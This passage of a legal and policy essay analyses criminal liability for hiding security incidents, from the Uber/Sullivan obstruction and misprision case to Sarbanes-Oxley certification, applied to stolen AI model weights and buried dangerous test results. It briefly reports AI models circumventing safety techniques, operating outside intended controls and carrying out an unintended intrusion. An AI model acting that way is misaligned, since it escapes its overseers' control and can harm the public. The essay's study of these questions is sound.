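The government's fullest reply is in its Supreme Court filing. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Laing, 2026) argues that Sullivan set out to "bribe the hackers into silence" and authorized a "categorically false statement" to the FTC about the security of Uber's data. It rejects the idea that he was only doing his job, on the ground that Uber fired him when the truth came out. This last argument is weak because the management that fired him was new, and the chief executive he had worked for during the breach had approved the payment.

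The defense is most convincing about the dealings with the hackers. Even Khosrowshahi testified that it was right to pay to keep customers' data safe, and that the mistake was failing to disclose the breach. Orrick went further at sentencing, telling the lawyers that the government's argument about the non-disclosure agreement "doesn't really fly" because the agreement was part of solving the problem, not a cover-up. Sauer and colleagues respond that Orrick was only observing how successfully Sullivan had bottled up the breach, but that is hard to reconcile with what he said.

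Orrick had nevertheless refused to overturn the verdict. In January 2023 he ruled that a reasonable jury could see the payment and the agreement as ways of keeping the breach from the FTC. The two positions are compatible, because a judge reviewing a verdict asks what a jury could have found, and at sentencing he can give his own view of the agreement, which may differ.

The defense is much weaker on Sullivan's dealings with the FTC and Khosrowshahi. Cariello and colleagues write that Sullivan had not drafted or signed the submissions to the FTC and had not read some of them, which implies that he had read others. A company that pays hackers to delete data does not need a contract stating that they never took it. An executive who believed he had handled an incident properly would have had little reason to mislead his new boss about it a year later.

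### Obstruction needs an open investigation

Prosecutors charged Sullivan under section 1505 of the federal criminal code, which covers proceedings before federal agencies and inquiries by Congress. For an agency proceeding, they have to prove three things:

1. A proceeding was pending before a federal department or agency.
2. The accused knew about it.
3. The accused intentionally tried, "corruptly", to influence, obstruct or impede it.

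"Corruptly" means with an improper purpose. The statutory definition includes making misleading statements and withholding or concealing information. The attempt does not have to succeed, and Orrick told the jurors that obstruction had to be a substantial aim of Sullivan's but not necessarily his main one.

Prosecutors easily proved the first two elements, since the investigation was open and Sullivan had just testified in it. The parties disputed whether the government also had to prove a "nexus", meaning a link between his conduct and the investigation. The Supreme Court has required one under several similar statutes. Under that requirement, the conduct must have the "natural and probable effect" of obstructing the proceeding, and the accused must know that it is likely to do so.

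This protects people from conviction for ordinary business decisions that happen to leave an agency less informed. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello, 2026) argues that Sullivan's handling of the hack was such a decision. The FTC was studying Uber's general security practices, and in an investigation of more than two years it had never asked about the bug bounty program. But the FTC had asked about other unauthorized access to personal data. If the hack was unauthorized access, as both courts held, that question covered it even though the payment was called a bounty.

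At trial, the government opposed instructing the jury that section 1505 requires a nexus, and Orrick, following Ninth Circuit precedent, gave no such instruction. In May 2024, during the appeal, the government conceded that the statute does require a nexus but argued that the jury instructions had already implied one. The Ninth Circuit agreed, holding that jurors who found that Sullivan had tried to obstruct the one investigation in question had not needed a separate instruction, and that the evidence was enough to show a nexus anyway.

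According to Sullivan's lawyers, courts in the Second and Seventh Circuits, which include New York and Chicago, would have given the nexus instruction. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so that disagreement remains. *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello, 2026) points out that the Ninth Circuit's model instructions still tell judges they need not add a nexus element. An AI executive on trial in San Francisco could therefore be judged by a jury that was never told about the requirement.

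### Whose duty was it to speak?

Much of the case against Sullivan concerned information he had withheld, but the FTC had sent its demand to Uber, not to him, which raised the question of whether he had a duty to disclose. His lawyers asked Orrick to instruct the jury that it could rely on his withholding of information only if it found that he had a duty to disclose that information to the FTC, but Orrick refused.

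In its amended opinion, the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether he should have agreed. It relied instead on section 2(b) of the criminal code. Under that section, a person who "willfully causes an act to be done" is as guilty as if he had done it himself, as long as the act would be a federal offense if he or someone else did it directly. Sullivan's side conceded that Uber had a duty to respond to the FTC's formal inquiries. If Sullivan willfully caused Uber to leave the breach out of its answers, he was therefore guilty of obstruction whether or not he personally had a duty to the FTC.

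The court took this reasoning from *United States v. Singh* (2020), a case about false campaign finance records. Singh had no duty to report the contributions, but the campaign did, and that was enough to convict him of causing the false reports.

The original and amended opinions in *United States v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025) use the "causing" theory differently. The original held that Orrick was right to leave out the instruction on personal duty, because the prosecutors had charged both theories together and one of them did not require such a duty. The amended opinion drops that holding. It assumes for the sake of argument that Orrick should have given the instruction, but finds that the omission made no difference. McKeown reasons that, on the evidence at trial, no jury could have found that Sullivan withheld information to obstruct the FTC without also finding that he had caused Uber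 to break its duty.

The amended version is narrower and gives later defendants more room to contest liability, though the result for Sullivan was the same. Suppose an agency is investigating an AI company, and a researcher who has no part in the company's response knows of a stolen model and tells no one. A jury might well find that the researcher kept quiet on purpose without finding that the researcher caused the company's silence. The Ninth Circuit has not decided whether section 1505 covers that person.

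Senior executives have a harder time arguing that they did not cause a company's silence, because they can usually determine what it tells an agency. Sullivan argued that he could not have caused Uber's silence because he had told its chief executive about the breach. The court rejected this argument in a footnote because it had no legal support and did not address everything he was accused of withholding. A security officer who tells the chief executive about a breach and then helps hide it from the agency can therefore still be convicted. By the same logic, a chief executive who approves the silence could be guilty of causing it, although prosecutors would have to prove that the executive knew of the investigation and meant to obstruct it. Orrick's instruction on "willfully" also required the jury to find that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful.

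The causing theory applies only if the company itself had a duty to speak. Uber's duty came from the FTC's demand. *The Fallout From the First Trial of a Corporate Executive* (Dwyer, 2022) notes that no generally applicable statute at the time required companies to report data breaches to the federal government. Dwyer, a former federal prosecutor, reads the obstruction charge as resting mainly on the fact that Sullivan kept dealing with the FTC after the hack without updating what he and Uber had told it. He thinks companies can cope with that rule, since most lawyers would already advise a company under investigation to tell the regulator about a major new incident, but he finds the misprision charge far more troubling.

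### Misprision needs someone else's felony

Misprision, under section 4 of the criminal code, does not require an investigation. The prosecution has to prove four things:

1. Another person committed and completed a federal felony.
2. The accused knew about it.
3. The accused did not notify the federal authorities.
4. The accused took some active step to conceal it.

In the Ninth Circuit, the accused must also have known that the crime was serious enough to carry more than a year in prison.

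The felony in Sullivan's case was the hackers' violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a protected computer "without authorization" and obtaining information from it. Sullivan argued that Uber had authorized the access afterward, through the bug bounty agreement, so there was no felony to conceal. The court disagreed, because authorization depends on whether the hacker had permission at the time of access. McKeown adds that if a company could grant permission retroactively, it could presumably withdraw it retroactively too, which would turn honest security researchers into criminals. She also points out that hackers could steal data and demand immunity as part of the ransom.

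Sullivan's fallback argument was that he had believed the agreement made the hack legal. The court pointed out that an agreement meant to do that would have described the hack accurately. A year later, he was still calling the hackers "unauthorized" in an email to Khosrowshahi. There was also evidence that he knew hacking was a serious crime, since he had helped prosecute a case under the same act and had signed a plea agreement that gave the maximum sentence as five years.

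The amended opinion misstates the offense. The statute applies to a person who knows of a felony and "conceals and does not as soon as possible make known the same" to a judge or another federal authority. McKeown's paraphrase replaces "and" with "or", which would make a criminal of anyone who knew of a federal felony and kept quiet. The error did not affect the outcome, because Orrick had told the jury that it must find an active step to conceal the crime, and the appeal on this count concerned only whether there was a felony and what Sullivan knew. Nothing in the opinion suggests that the court meant to abolish the requirement of active concealment. But a prosecutor with a weak case could quote the paraphrase, so a defense lawyer should be ready to cite the statute's wording in response.

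Even on the correct reading, Dwyer considers misprision extraordinarily broad. A company that discovers an intrusion usually knows that somebody has committed a felony, and large companies may discover intrusions every day. Many have legitimate reasons to keep an incident confidential when no law requires a report, but almost anything they do to keep it confidential could later look like an active step of concealment. Companies that pay ransoms often do so partly to prevent publication. Bug bounty programs often use non-disclosure agreements, which conceal by definition. Security teams limit who knows about an incident while they work out what happened. The agreement in Sullivan's case contained a false statement, but Dwyer doubts that prosecutors needed one for this charge.

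Others in the profession shared the alarm, though Axios reported that the case had split the security community. Two industry groups, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Security Innovation Network, filed an amicus brief with the Ninth Circuit, and friends, family and colleagues sent Orrick 186 letters supporting Sullivan. His lawyers said in a petition for rehearing, quoted in MLex's *Former Uber security officer asks US appeals court to revisit conviction* (2025), that the government had never before prosecuted an individual over a company's handling of a cybersecurity incident.

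After the verdict, U.S. Attorney Stephanie Hinds said that her office expected companies to alert customers and "appropriate authorities" when hackers steal data, and would not tolerate executives who conceal important information from the public. Dwyer objects that this sounded as though a general duty to report already existed, though Hinds also said that her office would prosecute such conduct where it violates federal law. Dwyer wants the Justice Department to say in writing when it would charge misprision, and doubts that it needs the charge at all against a company that has met its reporting duties, has not lied to the government and has not tried to obstruct an investigation.

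His criticism of the statute is persuasive, but it helps Sullivan less, because the FTC had asked about breaches like this one. The jury also convicted him of misprision, a separate crime that did not depend on the FTC's involvement. The main acts of concealment behind that conviction were the payment and the agreement, which Orrick later described as part of solving the problem.

### The same charges after a theft of model weights

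In the opening example, an outsider copies the weights of an unreleased model, and the chief security officer changes the passwords but tells nobody outside the company. Is the officer guilty of a crime under Sullivan's case?

A misprision charge looks promising at first. Breaking into a developer's computers and copying its weights is the same kind of crime as the Uber hack, and the weights are valuable enough to make the crime a felony. It would probably also be theft of a trade secret, a separate federal felony that could apply even if the thief were an employee with permission to use the computers. An officer who has read the logs knows what happened. The officer may not have Sullivan's background as a prosecutor, but a jury could infer that a security professional knows hacking can lead to prison.

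The charge fails on the last element because the officer has taken no active step to conceal the theft. Changing the passwords is a repair, and silence alone is not an active step. The officer would be guilty only if "and" were misread as "or".

The answer would change if the officer actively concealed the theft. The officer might pay the thief to delete the weights and sign a non-disclosure agreement, order an engineer to describe the theft as a routine outage in the incident report, or tell the staff that no investigation exists. Any of these could count as an active step, and misprision would fit if the officer also failed to tell the federal authorities. The payment is the hardest to judge because it might be the only way to stop the thief from passing on a dangerous model, although nobody can verify that the thief has deleted every copy. An officer who paid and called the FBI the same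 day would face little risk of a misprision charge.

That call would be enough even if the company never told its customers, the public or the state of California, because the offense concerns what federal authorities know about a crime and gives no one else a right to hear about the incident. A report to California's Office of Emergency Services would not by itself satisfy section 4, which requires notice to a federal judge or official, though such a report would make concealment much harder to prove.

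The obstruction charge used against Sullivan falls away unless a federal agency or Congress already has an inquiry open. At Uber the FTC had been investigating for well over a year when the hackers wrote. Most AI companies that discover a theft will not be in that position, and the officer's silence, however deliberate, would not obstruct a proceeding that does not exist. An inquiry by a state agency would not do either, because section 1505 covers only federal ones. (Falsifying records is different, since section 1519 can apply before an investigation begins.)

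The causing theory cannot fill this gap. It let prosecutors charge Sullivan based on Uber's duty to answer the FTC, but it does not create a corporate duty or a proceeding to obstruct. If no federal agency has questioned a developer and no federal statute requires it to report, the developer has no such duty for its officer to violate.

Timing therefore matters. Suppose the FTC opens an investigation into the developer's security a month after the theft and demands a list of all unauthorized access to its systems. An officer who knows about the investigation and omits the theft from the company's answer is in nearly the same position as Sullivan. If the FTC never makes such a demand, the officer can keep the theft secret indefinitely without violating section 1505. An agency that hasn't heard about a theft may have no reason to make one.

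Concealing a dangerous capability finding is not misprision, because misprision requires an underlying felony and a test result is not a felony. Concealing an intrusion that a model carried out without any person intending it, as in the Hugging Face attack, is not misprision either, because a model cannot commit a felony and no human committed one.

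## Certification: what Sarbanes-Oxley makes executives sign

The officer who changes the passwords and tells nobody is hard to prosecute because they have said nothing false. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 deals with a similar problem in securities law by requiring executives to make a statement and punishing those who know it is untrue. Congress passed the Act after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, whose former chief executives both denied knowing that the accounts were false.

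The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify, in a signed statement, that its financial reports are accurate. They face penalties if they certify a report they know is false. If AI executives had to certify safety reports in the same way, an executive who knew about a stolen model would have to disclose it or sign a lie. This would work only if the reports had to cover thefts and the executive signing knew about the theft.

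### What the two officers sign

Public companies report every quarter and every year to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. Each officer signs two certificates with each report. In the one that section 302 requires, the officer states that:

- the officer has reviewed the report
- to the officer's knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no omission that makes it misleading
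- to the officer's knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition
- the signing officers are responsible for the company's controls, have designed them so that material information reaches them, and have evaluated whether they work
- the officers have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees who matter to those controls

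Section 302 has no criminal penalty of its own, and the SEC enforces it through civil cases. The criminal penalties are in section 906, codified as section 1350 of the federal criminal code. Section 906 requires a shorter certificate, in which the officer states that the report fully complies with the SEC's reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects.

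Section 1350, as printed in FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, sets two tiers of punishment. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. An officer who does so "willfully" faces up to 20 years and $5 million. The distinction is puzzling because an officer who knowingly certifies a false report almost always does so deliberately. The usual explanation is that a willful violation also requires the officer to know that they are breaking the law, but courts have heard too few cases to settle the question.

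A chief executive cannot personally check the work of 50,000 employees, so the certificates depend on "disclosure controls", the procedures by which a company records what it has to report and passes it up to the people who sign. Many large companies also collect signatures from more junior employees. A regional controller signs for the region's accounts, a head of sales confirms that there are no side deals with customers, and a committee of lawyers and accountants reviews the draft before the two officers sign it. The act does not require these lower signatures, but executives who risk prison have reason to want them. At an AI developer, the chain of signatures could begin with the engineer who tests models for biological weapons risks.

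The SEC can penalize a company for poor disclosure controls even if its executives were honest. In 2019 a journalist told First American Financial, a title insurer, that a software flaw was exposing its customers' documents. Senior executives responded publicly without knowing that the company's security staff had found the flaw months earlier and not fixed it. The company paid about $488,000 to settle the SEC's case. OpenAI has said that the leaders handling its July 5 incident also did not know what other employees had seen. A duty to maintain disclosure controls addresses that problem more directly than any crime of concealment could.

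### Pleading ignorance after signing

Executives accused of accounting fraud can say that they left the accounts to their accountants. The certificate makes this defense harder to sustain, because they have already stated in writing that they reviewed the report and built a system for reporting problems to them. If they claim ignorance, they admit that the system failed or that the review was a formality.

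The certificate also sets the date on which the signer's knowledge matters. Nobody outside OpenAI can say when any of its leaders understood what the agents had done. If a leader had signed a certificate on June 30, a prosecutor would need to show only what that person knew that day.

The prosecutor would still have to prove that knowledge, and the first trial of a chief executive under the act showed how hard this can be. HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Its founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had certified its reports after the act took effect. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him, and one had secretly recorded conversations with him for the FBI. Scrushy's lawyers argued that the finance chiefs had carried out the fraud and deceived their boss. In June 2005 a jury in Birmingham,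 Alabama, acquitted Scrushy on all 36 counts, including those concerning the certificates.

In 2009 a state judge, hearing a shareholders' lawsuit without a jury, found that Scrushy had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. Civil cases require less proof than criminal ones, so this finding does not strictly conflict with his criminal acquittal.

The certificates contributed to convictions at HealthSouth. Weston Smith, a former finance chief, pleaded guilty in 2003 to charges that included false certification. His was the first conviction of its kind, but he had confessed.

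Prosecutors have rarely charged executives under section 906. A false certificate usually accompanies a larger fraud, which prosecutors can charge under statutes that judges and juries know better. The securities fraud offense created by the same act carries up to 25 years in prison. False certificates may therefore be more common than section 906 cases, but an executive is very unlikely to go to prison for the signature alone.

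### Falsified records

Sarbanes-Oxley also created section 1519 of the criminal code, which makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter, conceal or falsify a record with the intent to impede or influence a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. It applies to employees at any level, in private companies as well as public ones. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

Unlike the obstruction charge in the Uber case, section 1519 does not require a pending proceeding. It covers acts done "in relation to or contemplation of" a federal matter, so a person can violate it before any agency knows about an incident. Prosecutors use it far more than section 906, including against police officers who falsify reports about their use of force.

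Suppose the chief security officer orders an engineer to log the theft of the weights as a routine outage. If the officer did so to keep the FBI from investigating, the false entry would violate section 1519, even if the FBI had never contacted the company. Deleting the access logs for the same reason would also violate it. An officer who tells nobody about the theft but doesn't touch any records has not violated section 1519.

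The offense is harder to apply to a dangerous capability finding, because the executive's intent must concern a federal matter. An executive who alters a test result before sending it to a federal agency for a voluntary review probably commits the offense, but altering the same result to mislead customers or the state of California probably isn't covered.

### Did certification make reports more honest?

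Financial reporting improved after 2002 by some measures. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, studied how American companies adjusted their profits between 1987 and 2005. Manipulation through accounting estimates, such as lowering the expected number of customers who will fail to pay, rose steadily until 2002 and then fell sharply. But manipulation through business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward, increased after the act. Executives had apparently switched to a method that carried less legal risk for them but was possibly worse for the company.

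Even the good half of that result is hard to attribute to certification. The same act created a regulator for auditors, barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit, strengthened audit committees and lengthened sentences for fraud. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had collapsed a few weeks earlier. Every public company had to start certifying at almost the same time, so researchers had no comparable group of companies without certification. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed the research and concluded that reporting quality seemed to have risen, but that the evidence on the cause was weak.

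Researchers have had more success measuring the effects of section 404, which requires managers to assess their company's accounting controls. Smaller companies got extra time to comply, so *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) could compare companies just above and below the cutoff of $75 million in publicly held shares. Those that had to comply reported more conservative earnings, but compliance was expensive. This is better evidence than comparing one year with another, but it concerns a different rule from the certification requirement.

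The closest thing to a separate test of certification was an SEC order in June 2002, a month before the act, that required the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. If the oath gave investors new information, share prices should have moved when executives signed or failed to sign. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no such reaction. Hirtle (2006) found that shares in bank holding companies did rise on certification, especially at banks whose finances were hard for outsiders to judge. Neither result shows whether the oath made executives more honest, because an executive might have corrected the accounts for fear of signing a false statement even if investors ignored the signature.

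The most troubling evidence for anyone who wants to copy the system concerns companies that failed to report weak controls. Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that corrected their accounts because of errors caused by weak controls, and found that only a minority had reported the weaknesses while the accounts were wrong. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice, Weber and Wu compared the two groups after the corrections came out and found no sign that the companies that had kept quiet suffered more. The companies that had reported weaknesses were more likely to face class actions and to lose their managers and auditors.

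One likely reason is that an earlier admission helps a plaintiff prove that managers knew about the problem. The researchers also could not fully rule out that the companies that admitted problems had worse ones to begin with. Either way, an executive who read these results would not conclude that admitting a problem is to their advantage.

Certification probably led to the internal sign-offs, because companies created them to protect the people signing. The fall in paper manipulation has too many other possible causes to attribute it to certification.

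### Dangerous to the public, immaterial to investors

Both certificates concern "material" information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. This standard is the main obstacle to using the existing rules for AI safety. If Alphabet, Google's parent company, found that an unreleased model could help a layperson make a pathogen and quietly shelved the model, its revenue might not change. The finding would alarm a health ministry but would not interest someone deciding whether to buy the shares.

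Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, measured the extent to which AI harms appear in securities filings. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, then sorted both into 24 types of risk using language models checked against human coders. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the event. In half of those cases, the company mentioned that type of risk in neither filing.

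Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, a category that includes errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. When a filing did cover the risk, the company seldom updated the passage to mention the incident.

Company size also seems to affect disclosure. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may not be material to companies that large.

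These figures do not measure concealment. The databases rely on press coverage, so they omit incidents that companies successfully hid, and the researchers do not treat a missing disclosure as a violation. Most of the incidents were also unlike the ones at issue here. A theft of weights would count as a security failure, which filings cover fairly well, and the share of incidents whose type never appeared in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a match meant only that the company had warned about that type of risk, so a company can pass this test while hiding every actual incident.

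Since 2010, Congress has required mine operators to include safety violations and deaths in their SEC reports, even when they are not material to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries in American mines fell afterward. A similar rule for AI developers could put defined incidents into reports that the chief executive and chief financial officer already certify, though it would apply only to public companies.

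### When an AI developer goes public

In June 2026, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a company files before first selling shares to the public. The public version followed in October. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In the filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models operating outside its intended controls. It also says it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are, because they have got better at circumventing some safety techniques.

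Officers and directors sign a company's S-1, and investors can sue them if it is materially misleading, but Sarbanes-Oxley certification starts with the first quarterly or annual report after the registration takes effect. From then on, Anthropic's chief executive and finance chief would have to certify a report every three months and maintain disclosure controls. The company would also have to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it was material. A theft of its best model's weights would be hard to call immaterial, since the models are what Anthropic sells.

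For other incidents, a prosecutor would object that the filing's warnings are too broad to be false. A statement that models could escape their controls is true even if none ever does, and it still sounds adequate after one has. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a different complaint in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

Courts have started to limit this. In 2018 Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed private profile data. According to a shareholder lawsuit, staff warned executives in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. In its next two quarterly reports, both certified by its chief executive and finance chief, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed the main claims to proceed, reasoning that a company can mislead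 investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has come true. Alphabet later settled for $350 million, and nobody faced criminal charges.

If an AI developer went public, its executives would have to sign Sarbanes-Oxley certifications, but these would cover only what matters to investors. Protecting everyone else would require a different certification.

### A safety certificate and a dangerous test result

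A certificate modeled on section 302 might read:

> I have reviewed this safety report. To my knowledge, it contains no false statement about what the company's models can do and leaves out no test result or incident that a reader would need to judge the danger those models pose to the public.

If an executive knowingly has a bioweapon result cut from the company's safety report and then signs a certificate that nothing important is missing, the case is about as simple as such cases get, provided Congress has attached a penalty like section 906's. The main evidence would be the company's tests and the edited drafts.

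Suppose instead that the head of safety cut the result and the chief executive signs without knowing. The chief executive is not guilty. The head of safety has not signed the certificate, but prosecutors could argue, as in the Uber case, that he or she willfully caused the false statement. An internal sign-off from the head of safety would make this much easier to prove.

The test result may be the weak point. Suppose ten volunteers believed to be untrained try to plan a biological weapon with the model's help, and four succeed. The testers then learn that two of the four had studied microbiology, so they repeat the test with ten new volunteers, of whom one succeeds. The company publishes only the second test. The published report would be the same whether the scientists honestly considered the first test spoiled or used the two microbiologists as an excuse to bury a frightening result.

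Accounting fraud is often easier to identify because accountants have written rules. WorldCom recorded billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments, which the rules did not allow. Safety testers have no comparable rule about how many volunteers to recruit or when to discard a test. It might therefore be more useful for the officer to certify a narrower claim that both the officer and a jury can check, such as that the report lists every biological weapons test the company ran on the model, including tests it considers flawed.

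Under any certification requirement, a finding made the day after an executive signs would stay out of the certified record until the next report. Certification could therefore supplement a rule requiring prompt incident reports, but could not replace it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A dispute over one sentence in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how the certificate might apply to a real case. The sentence was about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The ability to speed up AI research counts as a dangerous capability because outsiders have less time to check each model when models help build their successors.

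Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI's acceleration of the company's research. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to be improving at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the cause. The August report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

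METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under a factor of two, and that the company suspected the true figure was lower. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

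METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low. The review also judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by then.

An officer who had signed the safety certificate in August would probably not have signed an untrue statement, because the sentence matched the company's central estimate. The second half of the certificate, on omissions, is more of a problem, because readers who knew that Anthropic's policy depended on a doubling would have wanted to know that the company considered one plausible. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015), a civil securities case, that a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. By that standard, the omission is open to criticism.

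A criminal charge would also require that the officer knew the report was misleading. Most of the evidence here points against that. Anthropic gave METR the private version, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to keep the contents secret. The same August report disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, described that kind of candor as a pleasant surprise, since the company did not have to reveal so much. A prosecutor could reply that METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already criticized the company's February report on the same topic for overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration short of full automation. That criticism is some evidence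 that Anthropic knew the topic needed care, but not that anyone lied.

The number was also very uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the speedup at about two by October, three months after the period the August report covered. METR's main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but equally reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, as Brinsa reports. Outside experts had not expected much acceleration either. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

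People were measuring different things. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues disagreed, argued in July that AI had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, partly because they were merging eight times as much code as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Both could be right, and the models could still be improving at less than twice the old rate, because research also depends on computing power. Cotra estimates that researchers would need to work roughly four to nine times faster for the overall rate of progress to double.

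Three officers with different beliefs could each have signed that August report. The first believes the central estimate. The second has seen estimates above and below 2 and settles on the lower ones, hoping for more time before the threshold applies. The third privately thinks the true figure is 2.3. All three would sign the same sentence, but only the third would be lying. The second is the hardest case, because people who want a number to be low often come to believe that it is. A jury could tell the three apart only from what they wrote or said at the time, and outsiders cannot see most of the evidence, because Anthropic had METR redact the majority of what METR found most informative.

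Anthropic says the redactions protect information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He also said that the redactions did make METR's work harder to check. Cotra reports that the company wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That wording is consistent with the August sentence, but the threshold also covers progress the company expects, and Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

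Certification might have affected how the report was drafted more than it affected any court case. A nervous officer could have insisted on publishing the private version's caveat, which would have been an improvement. The officer could equally have removed the number and signed a report saying only that AI was making research faster. That statement would be true whether the speedup was 1.1 times or three times, and it would have told the public less than Anthropic did.

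## Crimes of staying silent about a known danger

A chief security officer who discovers that model weights were stolen, changes the passwords and tells nobody is safe from most federal charges. Executives in some other industries can be prosecuted for this kind of silence. If an importer learns that its household appliances catch fire, an officer who knowingly withholds that information from the government can go to prison, even if nobody has asked for it.

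Three American laws and one Chinese law come closest to making silence itself the crime:

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | State of mind | Time limit | Longest prison term | Known prosecutions of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Act (US) | Companies that make, import or sell the product, and their officers | Information suggesting a dangerous defect | Knowing and willful | "Immediately" | 5 years | One case, two executives convicted |
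| Penal Code section 387 (California) | Companies, and managers responsible for safety or testing | A serious danger that the people exposed cannot readily see | Knowing | 15 days, or immediately if the risk is imminent | 3 years | Apparently very few |
| 49 U.S.C. 30170 (US vehicles) | Anyone bound by the vehicle safety reporting rules | A defect that has killed or seriously injured someone | Specific intent to mislead the government | Set by the reporting rules, plus 30 days to correct | 15 years | Apparently none |
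| Criminal Law, Article 139-1 (China) | People with a duty to report accidents | A workplace safety accident | Intent | One hour for the head of the company | 7 years | Convictions, but no reliable total |

### Gree's dehumidifiers

Charley Loh and Simon Chu were part-owners and senior executives of Gree USA, a California company that imported dehumidifiers from China. A customer's video from July 2012 showed one of the machines burning, according to Mondaq's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution*. By that September, the two men had received several reports of fires and knew they had to inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution*. They told the commission nothing for at least six months. In the first four months of 2013, they sold another 285,596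 dehumidifiers, according to Courthouse News' *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (2025).

The Consumer Product Safety Act requires a company to report as soon as it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a seriously hazardous defect or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's rules generally allow 24 hours. The duty applies even if the company is unsure of the defect and nobody has been hurt. SB 53 sets a much higher threshold for when AI developers must report.

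For decades the Commission enforced this duty only through civil penalties against companies, according to Jones Day's *Landmark Enforcement Under US CPSA Leads to Sentencing of Corporate Executives* (2025). The old criminal provision applied only to people who broke the law after the Commission had notified the company of a violation, and the maximum prison term was one year, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Criminal penalties*. This made it almost useless against a hidden hazard, because the Commission could not send a notice about a hazard it didn't know about. In 2008 Congress removed the notice requirement and raised the maximum to five years.

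In November 2023 a jury in Los Angeles convicted Loh and Chu of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the United States by obstructing the Commission's work. It acquitted them of wire fraud, according to Foley & Lardner's *Lying Is More Expensive than Telling the Truth* (2023). Wire fraud requires a scheme to cheat someone out of money or property, which prosecutors do not need to prove for the reporting offense.

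Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40, and imposed small fines. The government had sought up to ten years each, and the defense had asked for probation. Arnold & Porter (2025) describe these as the first federal prison terms for executives over a failure to report a product hazard. Both men appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025). The U.S. District Court's judgment in *USA vs. Charley Loh* (2025) ordered Loh to surrender by September 15, 2025.

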